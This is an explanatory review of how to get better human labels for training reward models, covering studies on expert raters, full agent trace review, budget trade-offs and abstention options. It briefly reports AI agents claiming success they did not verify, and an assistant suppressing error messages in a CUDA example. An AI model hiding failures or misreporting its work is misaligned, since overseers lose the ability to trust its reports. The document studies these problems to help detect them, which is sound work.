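The training labels came from a language model, so the study doesn't test whether human raters would give better labels after seeing a simulated outcome. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since a table listed each product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. If a simulator leaves out a drug's side effect, the rater can't learn from it to penalise advice that causes that side effect, even if the assistant can't influence the simulation.

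### Paying for expertise

Expert raters can bring knowledge that a search tool can't supply, but a developer still has to decide what to ask them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as analysing a contract or drafting questions for jurors. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their field.

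For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers either scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts, or chose the better of two answers. The win rate is how often a method ranked the answer from the higher level above the other, with a tied score counting as half a win.

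| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Win rate | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Comparisons recovered the intended order better and took less than half the time. Answers from different levels scored the same on a given rubric criterion about three-quarters of the time, which may be one reason the rubrics did worse.

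But better answers also tended to be longer, and the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues had some of them return for 300 comparisons in which the lower-quality answer had been rewritten to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original preference for the better answer beyond chance. If that share applied to the overall win rate of 66.9%, the rate would fall to about 56% without the effect of length. Some of the effect may be legitimate, because covering more exceptions takes more words.

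The lawyers spent just over 242 hours on the judgments. The researchers value this time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, although some lawyers worked for free. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show how much the lawyers' expertise improved the labels. The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because a model told to write an excellent answer may not produce one that is better in every respect. The researchers also didn't train a model on either kind of label.

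### Reading every step of an agent's work

An agent that uses a computer may take dozens of actions before it reports success, and a rater who reads only that report must trust it. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators review the complete record of each run, including every screenshot, every action and the agent's stated reasoning. Three people judged each run independently. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the run together and decided.

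The annotators also had to mark a run as a failure if the agent gave the right answer without obtaining or verifying it on the computer. A reward based on such labels would favour agents that find or check their answers over agents that guess correctly.

The final set contains 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps and took about 800 hours of human work, or roughly 47 minutes per run. This includes time spent on disagreements, runs that the reviewers discarded and a second check of the hardest cases. Failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones, so a rater with a fixed time per run would have the least time per step for the runs most likely to contain a failure.

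Sun and colleagues then compared 27 AI judges with these labels. The judges often accepted failed runs in which the agent claimed success, and they relied more on the agent's account than on what the screen showed. On the 284 hardest runs, even the best judge agreed with the human verdict less than 70% of the time. This makes the human labels valuable. Reading every step plausibly improved them, but the researchers didn't measure what people would have decided from the final screen alone.

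A full record helps only if it contains the fact the rater needs. In the CUDA example, a rater who read every command would see that the assistant had suppressed error messages. But she would have to test the software to find out whether the installation had failed, because the commands look the same either way.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

These remedies are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to give up many ordinary labels to pay for them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on tasks with two possible answers. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and an unreliable one $0.10. A small language model produced the unreliable labels, and they trained a larger one, Llama-3 8B, first on those and then on the correct labels. For each budget, they looked for the mix of labels that gave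 the highest accuracy.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, the developer does best to buy only cheap labels, because a handful of good ones is too few for the model to learn the task. Once the developer has enough cheap labels, more of them add little, and good labels become the better purchase. With $257, the developer does best to spend roughly half the money on each kind, which makes nine in ten of the labels cheap ones.

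In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 correct examples were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B, but they did not reliably do so for the 8B version. When a model already contains the relevant knowledge, labels mainly serve to specify the task. If the same holds for reward models, a few careful labels might train a large one to reward accuracy instead of polish. Mallen and Belrose didn't test this, and their lower-quality labels came from a model, not from hurried people.

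The kind of mistake raters make matters at least as much as the price of a label. Suppose a checked preference label costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, while an unchecked one costs $0.10. If unchecked raters are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of 11 is right about 97% of the time for $1.10, so the cheap labels are competitive. If they are right only 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, and the single checked label is much better. If a polished error fools most of them, buying more cheap labels doesn't help.

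A few good labels can also have little effect when mixed with many cheap ones. Suppose 80% of 900 cheap labels favour a polished wrong answer and all ten checked labels favour the correct one. In the combined data, 79% of labels still favour the wrong answer. A developer can give the good labels more influence by training on them last, as Mallen and Belrose did, or by weighting them more heavily. The developer can also keep them out of training and use them to find errors in the cheap labels.

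Choosing which answers to check is harder. In one variant, Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples on which the partly trained model was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 but didn't help with larger budgets. This method would also miss an error that every cheap rater had accepted, because a reward model trained on those unanimous labels would be confident about it. To find errors that raters share, a developer therefore needs to check some answers at random, including those all the raters agree on.

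### Letting raters answer "cannot tell"

A cheaper measure is to let raters say that they don't know. In the two-dose example, 40 of 100 raters knew the right dose and the other 60 had to guess, so about 70 labels favoured it. The same numbers could come from 100 knowledgeable raters who disagree 70 to 30, and no later analysis of the labels could tell the two groups apart. With a "cannot tell" option, the first group would give 40 votes for the right dose, none for the wrong one and 60 abstentions, while the second would still split 70 to 30.

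Letting raters abstain can also prevent a wrong majority. If the 60 raters who would otherwise choose the wrong answer because it sounds more confident abstain instead, only the 40 correct votes remain.

A rater who answers "tie" has judged two programs equally good, while "cannot tell" means the rater couldn't judge them, for example because they can't read the programming language. Zhuo and colleagues let voters choose "Tie" or "Both Bad", but combined the two when they tested AI judges. Neither option records whether the voter understood the code.

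Raters may nevertheless call a tie because they lack information. Findeis and colleagues also had three people judge the pairs of long answers, and 18% of their verdicts were ties, even though the researchers had added errors to one answer in each pair. When the annotators chose an answer, they picked the right one about 77% of the time. If they had guessed at random instead of calling ties, their overall accuracy would have been about 72%. This is an estimate, since people who call two answers equal might still lean towards the right one when forced to choose.

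Raters will use a "cannot tell" option only if it doesn't lower their expected pay. Jain and colleagues let workers answer "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer in their analysis. If a company paid raters the same for abstaining as for a wrong answer, even a blind guess would pay better on average than abstaining. A company that can check some of the answers could instead pay, say, $1 for a correct label, $0.70 for "cannot tell" and nothing for a wrong label. A rater who wants to maximise her pay would then abstain whenever she thought her chance of being right was below 70%. Abstaining should pay less than a correct label, because otherwise she would have no reason to do the work.

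The harder problem is that people often don't know what they are missing. McAleese and colleagues let their contractors decline programs, but the contractors declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Yet lack of knowledge was one of the main reasons they missed bugs. The lay readers who accepted 87% of the low-accuracy medical answers probably wouldn't have abstained much either, given how trustworthy they found those answers.

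Raters tend to abstain on the most difficult subjects, so abstentions also leave gaps in the data. If a developer deletes them, the reward model will have few labels on a subject like cardiology and will extrapolate from what raters liked elsewhere, such as clear headings. A developer who keeps them can send those answers to a cardiologist, or train a second model to predict where raters can't judge and give the reward less weight there.
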